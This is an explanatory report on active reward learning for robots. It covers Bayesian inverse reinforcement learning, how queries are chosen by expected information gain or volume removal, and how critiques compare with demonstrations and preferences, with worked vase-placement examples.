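# Predicting a person's critiques to choose informative questions in reward learning

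## How a system learns a reward by asking questions

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour and answers, instead of following a goal a programmer wrote in advance. The system may watch the person do the task, or it may show the person a behaviour and ask them to judge it, a judgement that researchers call a critique. Answering takes time and attention, so some systems choose their questions carefully. They predict how the person would probably answer each possible question, then ask the one whose answer should be most informative. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) applied this idea to critiques of robot behaviour with an algorithm called ARC.

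### States, actions and rewards

For a household robot that has to put a vase on a dining table, a state describes the situation at one moment, including where the arm is, whether the gripper holds the vase, and where the cups stand. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as carrying the vase towards the centre of the table or setting it down. A policy is a rule that, for every state, either picks an action or gives each action a probability. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one run of the robot from the cupboard to the table.

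A reward function scores each state or behaviour by how much the person wants it. Most work in this field adds a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next.

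Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. But the right reward function is hard to write down, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots as one example of this difficulty. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person instead demonstrates the task, and the system looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration.

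A person's demonstration is usually consistent with many reward functions. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, may be happy with it anywhere on the table, or may want it above a cup that happened to be there. More demonstrations would not fully resolve this ambiguity, because even a complete policy is optimal under infinitely many reward functions. For example, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstration. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

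Demonstrations have practical faults too. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) notes that demonstrations to robots often fall short of the best behaviour, partly because people struggle to steer a robot with many joints by remote control. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

### A belief instead of a single answer

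*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed that the system should keep a probability distribution over reward functions instead of committing to one. This report calls that distribution the system's belief. The belief starts as a prior, which expresses the system's assumptions before it has any evidence. Each action the person takes then shifts probability towards the reward functions under which that action makes sense.

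To say how much sense an action makes, the method uses its Q-value. Q(s, a; R) is the total discounted reward, under reward function R, that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Suppose the robot holds the vase over the edge of the table and has two options: set it down there, or carry it to the centre, which takes one step more, and set it down there. Setting it down ends the task and earns a reward of 1 if the spot is one that the person wants, and 0 if not. Let γ be 0.9. The two actions then have these Q-values under two candidate reward functions:

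| Reward function | Set down at the edge | Carry to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| The person wants the vase in the centre | 0 | 0.9 |
| The person accepts any place on the table | 1 | 0.9 |

The remaining ingredient is a user model, an assumption about how probable each answer or action is under each reward function. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ):

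P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R)),

where the sum runs over all actions b that are possible in state s. This probability is the likelihood of the action. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows, the person takes the best action almost every time, and small differences in Q-value matter more.

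Bayes' rule gives the updated belief, called the posterior. The posterior probability of R is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of what the person did under R. Suppose both reward functions in the table have a prior probability of one half, β is 2, and the person chooses to carry the vase to the centre. The likelihood of that choice is 0.86 if the person wants the centre and 0.45 if any place will do. The posterior probability of "centre" is therefore 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.45), or about 0.66. With β = 10 it would be 0.79, because the system would give the choice more weight. When the person provides several actions, the system multiplies their likelihoods, which assumes that the choices are independent given the reward function.

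With two candidates, this calculation is easy to do by hand. A real task has a huge or infinite number of candidates, which makes it very hard to compute the constant that makes their probabilities add up to one. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing this constant by taking a random walk among reward functions. At each step, the algorithm makes a small random change to the current reward function and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new versions. If the new one is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is only a third as probable, the walk moves there with probability one third. The constant cancels because the algorithm uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. Over many steps, the walk visits more probable reward functions more often, so the list of visits can be used to approximate the belief.

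A change in the reward changes the Q-values, so the original method, PolicyWalk, needs extra computing time to solve the robot's planning problem again at each step. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler with much simpler steps that scales better than PolicyWalk.

A good belief is only useful if it leads to good behaviour, which researchers usually measure by policy loss. Policy loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of the robot's policy, both computed under the person's true reward function. In the vase example, a robot that sets the vase down at the edge when the person wants the centre has a policy loss of 0.9. If it walks to the centre when the person would have accepted the edge, the loss is only 0.1. The first mistake has nine times the loss of the second, which matters when choosing questions.

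### Measuring uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, with one term for each possible outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. The belief about the vase starts at 1 bit, like the fair coin, and falls to about 0.93 bits after the person carries the vase to the centre at β = 2, so the robot learns little from this one noisy choice between two actions.

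The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖P′) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / P′(i)), measures how much a new distribution P differs from an old distribution P′ and is zero when the two are identical.

### Asking for the right action

In active learning, the system, rather than the person, chooses the situations in which the person shows what they would do. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced what they describe as the first active learning algorithm for estimating rewards. After an initial demonstration, the algorithm picks a state and asks the person for the right action there. Later authors call this an action query.

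Lopes and colleagues chose which state to ask about by measuring uncertainty about the action. Uncertainty about the reward is a poor guide because, if only one action is possible in a state, the system learns nothing by asking about it, however unsure it is about the reward. Their algorithm draws reward functions from the belief and computes the optimal policy for each one. For every state and action, it sorts the probabilities that these policies assign to the action into a histogram and computes the histogram's entropy. It then averages each state's entropies over the actions and asks about the state with the highest average, where the optimal action varies most across the sampled reward functions.

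A toy test used 21 positions on a line from −1 to 1, with the reward peaking at 0.15. The initial demonstration showed only that one should move inwards from both ends. The algorithm then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the remaining interval each time. On a 15 by 15 grid where only the goal's location was unknown, the algorithm needed about a third as many samples as random questioning to reach the same error.

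Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage in choosing questions actively rather than at random on a 10 by 10 grid where every cell could have its own unrelated reward. An answer about one cell gave almost no information about any other, so choosing questions carefully could not help much. Gains from active learning depend on a reward function with some structure, such as one built from a few features that many states share. The experiments on both grids also used a shortcut, which found the single most probable reward function and sampled only near it. On a comparable grid of 100 states, sampling the full belief required solving around 12,000 planning problems, one for each sampled reward function, while the shortcut required about 70.

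Disagreement about an action does not always make the action important. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) instead scores each question by how much its answer is expected to improve the robot's later behaviour. It adapts expected myopic gain, a score that Cohn, Maxim and colleagues had developed for other kinds of question in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*. For each possible answer, the algorithm updates the belief and finds the best policy under the new belief. The gain is the value of that policy minus the value of the policy the robot would otherwise have followed, both judged by the new belief. Since the robot does not yet know the answer, the algorithm weights each gain by its answer's probability and adds them up. "Myopic" means that the algorithm looks only one question ahead.

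The two scores can differ widely, as the vase example shows. Before any question, the two reward functions are equally probable and imply opposite actions at the edge of the table, so the disagreement there is as large as it can be. Carrying the vase to the centre is worth 0.9 whatever the person wants, while setting it down at the edge is worth only 0.5 on average. With β = 2, even the answer "set it down" raises the probability that any place will do to only about 0.79, so carrying the vase still has the higher expected reward. No answer can change what the robot does, and the expected myopic gain is therefore zero. With β = 10, the same answer would make it nearly certain that any place will do, and the expected gain rises to about 0.04.

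Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain with the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues on a board of 21 by 21 cells with two regions that could each attract or repel the agent. A simulated user, a program that always gave the optimal action, answered the queries. When the discount factor was 0.2, so that only the cells near the start mattered, the entropy rule did about as well as random questions and expected myopic gain did clearly better. At 0.99 the gap shrank, and the entropy rule did better on the fourth and fifth queries. At 0.999 expected myopic gain was again the better rule. Expected myopic gain took about 200 times as long per query. In a simulated driving task with limited computing time, the best results came from a hybrid that used the entropy rule to shortlist queries and expected myopic gain to choose among them.

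Researchers are still interested in choosing demonstrations this way. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) still gives the cost of human demonstrations as the reason to do so.

### From single states to whole trajectories

Action queries can be hard for a person to answer. The person might see a picture of the robot with its arm half extended over the table and be asked which way it should move next. The right answer depends on how the arm got there and what it can do afterwards, and the person may not know which movements the robot has available. Cui and Niekum give both reasons for not using action queries. Showing the person a whole trajectory supplies the missing context, and they only have to recognise good and bad behaviour rather than produce it.

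Cohn and colleagues disagreed, calling action queries "arguably quite natural" for a person to answer, though they suggested presenting the state as a short video clip or an annotated picture. Neither paper settles the question, because programs, not people, answered the queries in both sets of experiments. The case for trajectories is plausible, and part of it does not depend on psychology, since one verdict on a stretch of a trajectory covers every state and action in it.

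Whatever the form of the question, a system that predicts answers before it asks repeats the same four steps:

1. It proposes candidate queries, such as states or trajectories that it could show the person.
2. It predicts the answers. For each query it averages the user model over the belief: P(answer | query) = Σ_R P(answer | query, R) P(R). For the vase at β = 2, the predicted answer is "carry" with probability 0.65 and "set down" with probability 0.35.
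3. It ranks the candidates by a selection rule and asks the best one. Expected myopic gain is one such rule; ARC uses expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that the system predicts from asking.
4. It updates the belief with the person's actual answer by Bayes' rule, and starts again.

The algorithm of Lopes and colleagues skips the second step because it measures the disagreement directly from the sampled policies. Systems that do predict answers use the user model both to choose the question and to interpret the reply, so a wrong assumption about the person can harm both.

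## Scoring a question by its predicted answers

Suppose a robot can show a person one of four trajectories, X, W, Y or Z, and the person will call it good or bad. The robot has narrowed the person's wishes down to two reward functions, R1 and R2, which it considers equally probable. Its user model gives these chances of hearing "good":

| Trajectory | If R1 is true | If R2 is true | Predicted chance of "good" |
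|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| W | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column gives the predicted answer, which for X is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The robot already knows what the person will say about Z, so showing it would waste the person's time. The answers about X and Y are equally unpredictable, but only X is worth showing, so the robot can't choose a trajectory by unpredictability alone. If the person calls X good, R1 becomes much more probable than R2. The person has a 0.5 probability of calling Y good under either reward function, so the robot learns nothing from the answer.

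### Expected information gain

To tell X from Y, the robot can work out what it would believe after each possible answer. Expected information gain is the entropy of the belief now, minus the average entropy of the belief after the answer:

Gain = H(R) − Σ_a P(a) H(R | a),

where a runs over the possible answers, P(a) is the predicted probability of answer a, and H(R | a) is the entropy of the belief once the robot has updated it on a. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the reward function and the answer.

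For X, the belief starts with an entropy of 1 bit. If the person says "good", Bayes' rule raises the probability of R1 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and a belief split 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits. If the person says "bad", the probability of R1 falls to 0.1 and the entropy is again 0.469. The gain is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The robot could also measure how far each answer would move its belief, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one. Either answer about X moves the belief from an even split to a 0.9/0.1 split, a divergence of 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

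The robot could also look at the answers instead of its beliefs about the reward. The predicted answer for X is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot knew that R1 was true, the answer would still have an entropy of 0.469 bits, because the person says "good" only nine times in ten. The entropy is the same under R2. Subtracting this from 1 bit again gives 0.531 bits.

These three calculations agree for every query. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give a derivation that runs as follows:

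H(R) − Σ_a P(a) H(R | a)
= Σ_a Σ_R P(a, R) log₂ [P(R | a) / P(R)]
= Σ_a Σ_R P(a, R) log₂ [P(a | R) / P(a)]
= H(a) − Σ_R P(R) H(a | R).

In the second line, both entropies are written as averages of logarithms and combined. Grouping the terms by answer gives the average divergence of the new belief from the old. The third line follows from Bayes' rule, P(R | a) / P(R) = P(a | R) / P(a). Splitting the logarithm gives the two terms in the last line, the entropy of the predicted answer and the average entropy of the answer given the reward function.

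The drop in entropy and the divergence are equal on average, but they can differ widely for a single answer. Suppose the robot already gives R1 a probability of 0.9 and shows X again. It expects "good" with probability 0.82. If the person says "bad", the belief returns to an even split, and its entropy rises by 0.531 bits. The robot is now less certain but has learned something important, and the divergence is large, at 0.737 bits. The more probable answer, "good", lowers the entropy by 0.374 bits but has a divergence of only 0.096 bits. Weighting each answer by its probability gives 0.211 bits by either measure. A rise in entropy after one answer is therefore not evidence that the robot chose its question badly.

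The last line of the derivation is the most convenient to compute. The original definition requires a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate query, and a belief over continuous reward functions has an entropy that is awkward to estimate from samples. The last line needs only the probabilities that the user model assigns to a few answers. The robot draws M reward functions R₁, …, R_M from its belief and computes

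Gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_a Σ_i P(a | R_i) log₂ [P(a | R_i) / P̄(a)],

where P̄(a) is the average of P(a | R_j) over all the samples. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 sampled reward functions and searched a pool of 500,000 candidate queries, each with two possible answers.

The same line implies that the gain from any question cannot exceed the entropy of the predicted answer, which is at most 1 bit when there are two possible answers. A robot therefore needs about ten good-or-bad verdicts to single out one of 1,000 equally probable reward functions, even if the person never errs.

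### Two sources of uncertainty about an answer

Bıyık and colleagues read the last line as a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's. H(a) says how poorly the robot can predict the answer. Σ P(R) H(a | R) says how unsure the person would be when answering, given what they want. A good query has a high value of H(a) and a low value of the other term. The example, in bits, comes out like this:

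| Trajectory | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the reward were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| W | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| Y | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Z | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |

Y fails because all the uncertainty about its answer comes from the person. Perhaps the trajectory is good in some respects and bad in others, and the person could call it good or bad whichever reward function is true. Z fails because there is hardly any uncertainty to remove.

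W lies in between, and one of its answers is much more informative than the other. "Good" is more likely, with a probability of 0.7, but it raises the probability of R1 only from 0.5 to 0.64, a divergence of 0.06 bits. "Bad" lowers it to 0.17, a divergence of 0.35 bits. Most of the value of showing W comes from the chance that the person answers "bad".

These formulas use the uncertainty that the robot's user model attributes to the person, so a wrong model can make a poor question look good. The score also gives equal weight to all information about the reward, whether or not it affects what the robot will do. With β = 2, asking where to set down the vase has a gain of 0.14 bits, although no answer would change the robot's choice. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, call such queries potentially wasteful and propose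 selection rules that target behaviour instead.

### Volume removal

Volume removal was a popular alternative when Bıyık and colleagues wrote *Asking Easy Questions*. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had used it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). When a robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, it finishes by rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one. Volume removal leaves out the rescaling and measures how far their total has fallen below one.

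If the person calls X good, R1's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and R2's falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The total is then 0.5, so the answer has removed half the volume. If the person calls Y good, both weights fall to 0.25. That answer also removes half the volume, but R1 and R2 are still equally probable, so rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would restore the original belief.

What remains after answer a is always P(a), the predicted probability of that answer. The expected volume removed is therefore

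Σ_a P(a) (1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ_a P(a)².

This gives X and Y a score of 0.5 each, W 0.42 and Z 0.02. The formula does not include the person's own uncertainty, so volume removal cannot distinguish X from Y.

Bıyık and colleagues showed how badly this can go wrong. They studied comparisons, in which the person sees K trajectories and picks the one they like best. Their user model has the form used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with β = 1 and the reward of a whole trajectory ξ in place of a Q-value:

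P(pick ξ_i | R) = exp(R(ξ_i)) / Σ_j exp(R(ξ_j)).

Suppose the robot shows K copies of the same trajectory. The copies have equal rewards under any reward function, so the model gives each a probability of 1/K. The sum of the squares of K probabilities that add up to one reaches its minimum, 1/K, exactly when the probabilities are all equal. Volume removal therefore gives this query the highest possible score, 1 − 1/K, even though the robot can learn nothing from the answer. Expected information gain gives the same query a score of zero, the lowest possible.

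Unlike this proof, the published one squares the probabilities under each reward function and then averages the results, whereas the formula the robot computes averages first and then squares. Identical trajectories rank first either way, but X and Y tie only when averaging comes first. In the other order, Y would score 0.5 and X 0.18.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the score's many local peaks. An optimiser usually stops at one of them before it finds a pair of identical trajectories, which would have the highest score.

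Even when the trajectories differ, they may be too similar for a person to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second considered equally probable. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a perfectly reliable answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two.

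The person's uncertainty can greatly change how much information a question provides. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the person's favourite, and the person answers with β = 1. Someone who favours 3 metres per second would pick 4.9 over 5.1 55% of the time, and asking would gain about 0.007 bits. Asking them to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second would gain about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much. Volume removal scores both questions at 0.5.

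### Letting the person answer "about equal"

A person who cannot tell two trajectories apart has to guess if the robot insists on a choice. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested a third answer, "about equal". Their model, which builds on work by Krishnan from 1977, adds a number δ for the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(pick ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁))),

P("about equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(pick ξ₁) P(pick ξ₂).

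The formula for ξ₂ is the same with the two trajectories exchanged. When δ = 0, the "about equal" answer has zero probability and the model reduces to the ordinary two-answer model. The experiments used δ = 1. With that value, the model predicts that a person comparing two equally good trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If one trajectory is better by 3, the person picks it 88% of the time, says "about equal" 10% of the time and picks the worse one 2% of the time.

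With the third answer, a pair of identical trajectories also no longer gets the maximum score under volume removal. The three answers have probabilities of 46%, 27% and 27%, so the pair scores 0.64, slightly below the maximum of 0.67 for equally probable answers. This depends on the value of δ, though. If δ were ln 2, or about 0.69, each answer would have a probability of one third, and the pair would again get the maximum score. The pair's expected information gain is zero for any δ.

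A real robot would not know a person's δ. Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning it along with the reward. Ideally, the robot would still choose each question only for what it reveals about the reward, but that requires a fresh set of sampled reward functions for every value of δ under consideration. They used a method that needs less computation, choosing questions for their information about the reward and δ together, so part of what a question reveals may be about δ. They tested this method on 100 simulated users, whose δ they drew at random between 0 and 2. Knowing δ helped, but even without knowing it the robot learned faster than with forced choices.

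### Tests with simulated users and with people

The main simulations covered four tasks. One was an abstract linear system with six state variables. In Driver, a car shares a road with another vehicle. In Tosser, a robot throws a capsule-shaped object towards baskets. In Fetch, a robot arm reaches for a goal while avoiding an obstacle. The reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as the car's speed or its distance from the other vehicle, and the robot had to learn the weights. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 sets of weights at random and had a simulated user with each set compare pairs of trajectories.

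They measured learning by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights sampled from the robot's belief. It is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights. Expected information gain raised alignment faster than volume removal in all four tasks, with and without the "about equal" answer. The result also held when the computer designed trajectories freely instead of choosing from the pool of 500,000 queries. They ran this test on three of the tasks and left out Fetch because designing its trajectories would have taken too long.

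They also counted how often the simulated users gave wrong answers. The table shows averages per run, with the number of "about equal" answers in brackets:

| Task | Information gain, forced choice | Volume removal, forced choice | Information gain, "about equal" allowed | Volume removal, "about equal" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 (6.3) | 2.8 (11.4) |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 (9.0) | 2.2 (11.0) |
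| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 (8.8) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 (9.1) | 2.1 (11.3) |

With forced choices, information gain led to about 30% to 55% fewer wrong answers than volume removal. The reduction was greatest in the early questions, when a wrong answer can result in worse later questions. Information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its advantage on this measure comes largely from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal generates.

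Letting people answer that two trajectories were "about equal" reduced errors further, and those answers also gave the robot information about the weights. In an appendix to *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues report a test in which the robot discarded them. It then learned more slowly in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, and about as fast as before in the linear system.

These simulated users answered exactly as the robot's user model predicted, which favours a selection rule that relies on that model, so a study with people was a harder test. Fifteen participants answered questions about Driver and Tosser on a computer, and twelve answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. Bıyık and colleagues first asked them to rank the task's features by importance, to make their answers more consistent. Each participant then answered 30 forced-choice questions, 15 from each selection rule, in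 random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question.

After each choice, participants rated their agreement that it had been easy on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart. They found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs with these questions, a significant difference in Driver (p < 0.05) and Tosser (p < 0.005).

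At the end of Driver and Tosser, each participant saw two more trajectories, one optimised for the reward the robot had learned using information gain and the other for the reward it had learned using volume removal. Participants preferred the information gain trajectory in both tasks (p < 0.05). This is the study's most informative result because it concerns the behaviour people wanted, not just how easy they found the questions. The samples were small, but the study supports information gain over volume removal. It doesn't show how much active selection helps a person compared with random selection, because no participant answered randomly chosen questions.

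### Choosing one question at a time

Like expected myopic gain, expected information gain accounts for only the next question. An ideal robot would plan a whole series of questions, with each one depending on the answers before it. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems. Robots instead choose greedily, picking the best single question each time.

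The loss from a robot's greedy choices has a known limit for some submodular scores, which are scores with diminishing returns, where an item adds no more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller one. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, cites a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser and colleagues showing that if a submodular score never falls when the set grows, greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size. Without diminishing returns, a greedy method can do worse than random choice.

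*Asking Easy Questions* applied this theorem to expected information gain. According to its theorem, if the robot chooses from a finite set of queries, a greedy series is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the best series if it is ln(1/ε) times as long. To guarantee 95% of the best series' information, the robot would have to ask about three times as many questions as that series contains.

But the theorem concerns sets of questions that the robot fixes before it hears any answers. If the robot can choose each question in light of earlier answers, returns need not diminish, because an earlier answer can make a later question more informative. Suppose a person cares either about a robot's speed or about the height of its arm, and wants that one thing to be either high or low. The four possibilities are equally probable. If the robot asks whether the person prefers fast or slow movement,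 someone who cares about height will answer at random, so the gain is only 0.5 bits. If the robot first finds out that the person cares about speed, the gain from the same question is 1 bit.

Golovin and Krause showed in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) that the guarantee extends to choices of this kind if the expected benefit of an item never increases as observations accumulate. Expected information gain lacks this property, as the example shows. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), Myers, Bıyık and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only when the robot selects every query before seeing any result, and that otherwise greedy choice may not be within a constant factor of the best.

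Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew the claim in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), an extended journal version of *Asking Easy Questions*. They write that information gain provides no theoretical guarantee because it is submodular but not adaptive submodular. Ellis and colleagues repeated in 2024 that no guarantee is known.

Volume removal has the required property. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) discusses the proof and the resulting figure of 63%. However, the guarantee applies to the volume removed, which is a poor measure of learning. For example, a robot that kept showing two identical trajectories would remove the maximum possible volume. The rule with weaker theoretical support has performed better in experiments.

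### When to stop asking

To account for the person's time, Bıyık and colleagues give each query Q a cost c(Q), in the same units as the information gain. The robot asks the query with the largest gain minus cost, and stops if that difference is negative for every query.

In the opening example, suppose the robot asks a question only if the question's gain exceeds 0.1 bits. Showing X has a gain of 0.531 bits, so the robot shows it. If the person says "good", a second showing has a gain of 0.211 bits, so the robot shows X again. After a second "good", the gain falls to 0.030 bits and the robot stops, now assigning R1 a probability of 0.988. If the second answer had been "bad", the robot's belief would have returned to an even split and it would have continued.

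Like the user model, this calculation treats a second verdict on X as new evidence. A real person would probably repeat the first verdict, so a practical system would need other trajectories that separate R1 from R2 as well as X does.

Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that a robot should stop asking questions if and only if no single question is worth its cost. The information from a series of questions is the sum of what each adds to the ones before it. So if no question is worth its cost now, and none can become worth more later, no series of questions can be worth its total cost.

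The argument depends on diminishing returns, so it has the same gap as the guarantee for greedy choice. In the earlier example, the person cares about either speed or height. Suppose that asking which of the two matters has a cost of 1.1 bits, and that the questions "fast or slow?" and "high or low?" have a cost of 0.6 bits each. At the start, the first question would gain 1 bit and each of the others would gain 0.5 bits. Each gain is smaller than the question's cost, so the robot stops under the rule. But if it asked what matters and then asked the question that fits the answer, it would gain 2 bits for a total cost of 1.7 bits. The stopping rule is optimal for questions fixed in advance, but for a robot that adapts its questions to the answers, it is a sensible heuristic that can stop too soon.

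Bıyık and colleagues tested the heuristic in simulation. They gave a lower cost to pairs of trajectories that differed mainly in one feature, because people might find such pairs easier to interpret. They set the overall level of the cost using 100 simulated users, by finding the point where alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. With 100 new simulated users, the robot stopped asking questions close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. The result was similar when every question had the same cost.

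In these tests, the designers could set the cost because they knew the true reward and could see when learning had levelled off. With a real person, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of that person's time is worth, which the theory doesn't determine.

### Starting from a demonstration

The journal version by Bıyık and colleagues adds demonstrations to the method, in an algorithm called DemPref. The robot forms its initial belief from the person's demonstrations, then refines it with comparisons chosen by information gain or volume removal.

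Even one demonstration can save many questions. In simulations with volume removal, a robot that started with one demonstration needed 10 comparisons to reach a certain alignment. Without the demonstration, it needed 30 comparisons to reach the same alignment in Driver, 35 in a spacecraft landing task, and 20 in Fetch. More demonstrations were not always better. With three instead of one, the robot learned faster in the landing task and early in Driver, but more slowly in Fetch, where good demonstrations are hard to give. Poor demonstrations had concentrated the robot's belief on the wrong rewards, and the comparisons had to correct it.

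Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first because the robot can then adapt its questions to what it has already seen. This is true for a single question, since the robot picks the most informative one for its current belief. Their proof extends the claim to a series of questions, but that requires that picking the most informative question at each step produce a series at least as informative as any other, which is not guaranteed. In 100 simulated runs per task, with one ideal demonstration and 15 comparisons, demonstrating first was consistently better, but only slightly.

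They also compared DemPref with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on a physical Fetch robot. Fifteen participants trained the robot with both methods, giving five demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning and one demonstration plus 15 comparisons for DemPref. Participants judged that the robot did the task better after DemPref training and preferred DemPref for future use (both p < 0.05), but did not find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297).

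Several participants complained about the wait of about 45 seconds while the robot generated each question. One found it hard to see what the comparisons were about. This study used volume removal, so information gain might have produced clearer questions. But easy questions can also mislead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, citing Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey's *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), that a person who keeps getting questions chosen for their information gain may conclude that the robot has not understood what it has already learned.

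## What a critique tells the learner, compared with other kinds of answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. A critique takes less work. The robot shows one trajectory, and the person calls it good or bad, as a whole or segment by segment. But the answer is hard to interpret, because the person doesn't say what they compared the trajectory with.

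### What each kind of answer rules out

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, described many kinds of answer in a single mathematical form. They treat each answer as a choice from a set of options. The options may be explicit, like two videos on a screen, or implicit, like all the movements a person could have demonstrated. A grounding function ψ translates each option c into a trajectory, which has a reward. The probability that the person chooses c then follows the same rule as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning:

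P(c | R) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ_d exp(β R(ψ(d))),

where d runs over all the options. For example, a person watching a robot can switch it off or leave it alone. "Off" translates into a trajectory in which the robot stops at that moment, and "leave it alone" into the trajectory the robot was about to complete. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that stopping probably had the higher reward.

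When β is very large, an answer in effect rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies this model to demonstrations, preferences and corrections.

To compare the kinds of answer, suppose a robot can carry a vase in four ways, which the person ranks A, B, C, D from best to worst. The robot considers all 24 possible rankings equally probable. The person never makes a mistake when answering.

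| Kind of answer | What the person must do | Example | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Carry out the task, often by steering the robot | The person performs A | 6 |
| Correction | Notice a fault and change the movement | The robot performs B and the person changes it to A | 12, or 6 if the person could have changed it to anything and chose the best |
| Preference | Watch two trajectories and pick one | "A is better than B" | 12 |
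| Numerical rating | Place a trajectory on a scale and use the scale consistently | "A gets 4 out of 4", with one number for each rank | 6 |
| Critique | Watch one trajectory and judge it | "A is good" | 12 if "good" means the better half, 6 if it means the best |

The first demonstration rules out many rankings, but asking for another doesn't help because the person performs A again, so the robot never learns how B, C and D compare. With enough preferences, the robot can learn the whole ranking. Critiques can teach it more than demonstrations but less than preferences. If "good" means the better half, the robot can learn that A and B are good and C and D are bad, which leaves four possible rankings, but it can't learn which of the two good trajectories is better. These limits are looser when the reward depends on a few features that many trajectories share, because a verdict on one trajectory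 also provides information about others.

The robot can misread a demonstration if it is wrong about which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues point out that this risk exists whenever the set of options is implicit. For example, a person may move a robot arm slowly because the joystick can't move it any faster. A robot that assumes the person could have chosen any speed would conclude that they prefer slow movements.

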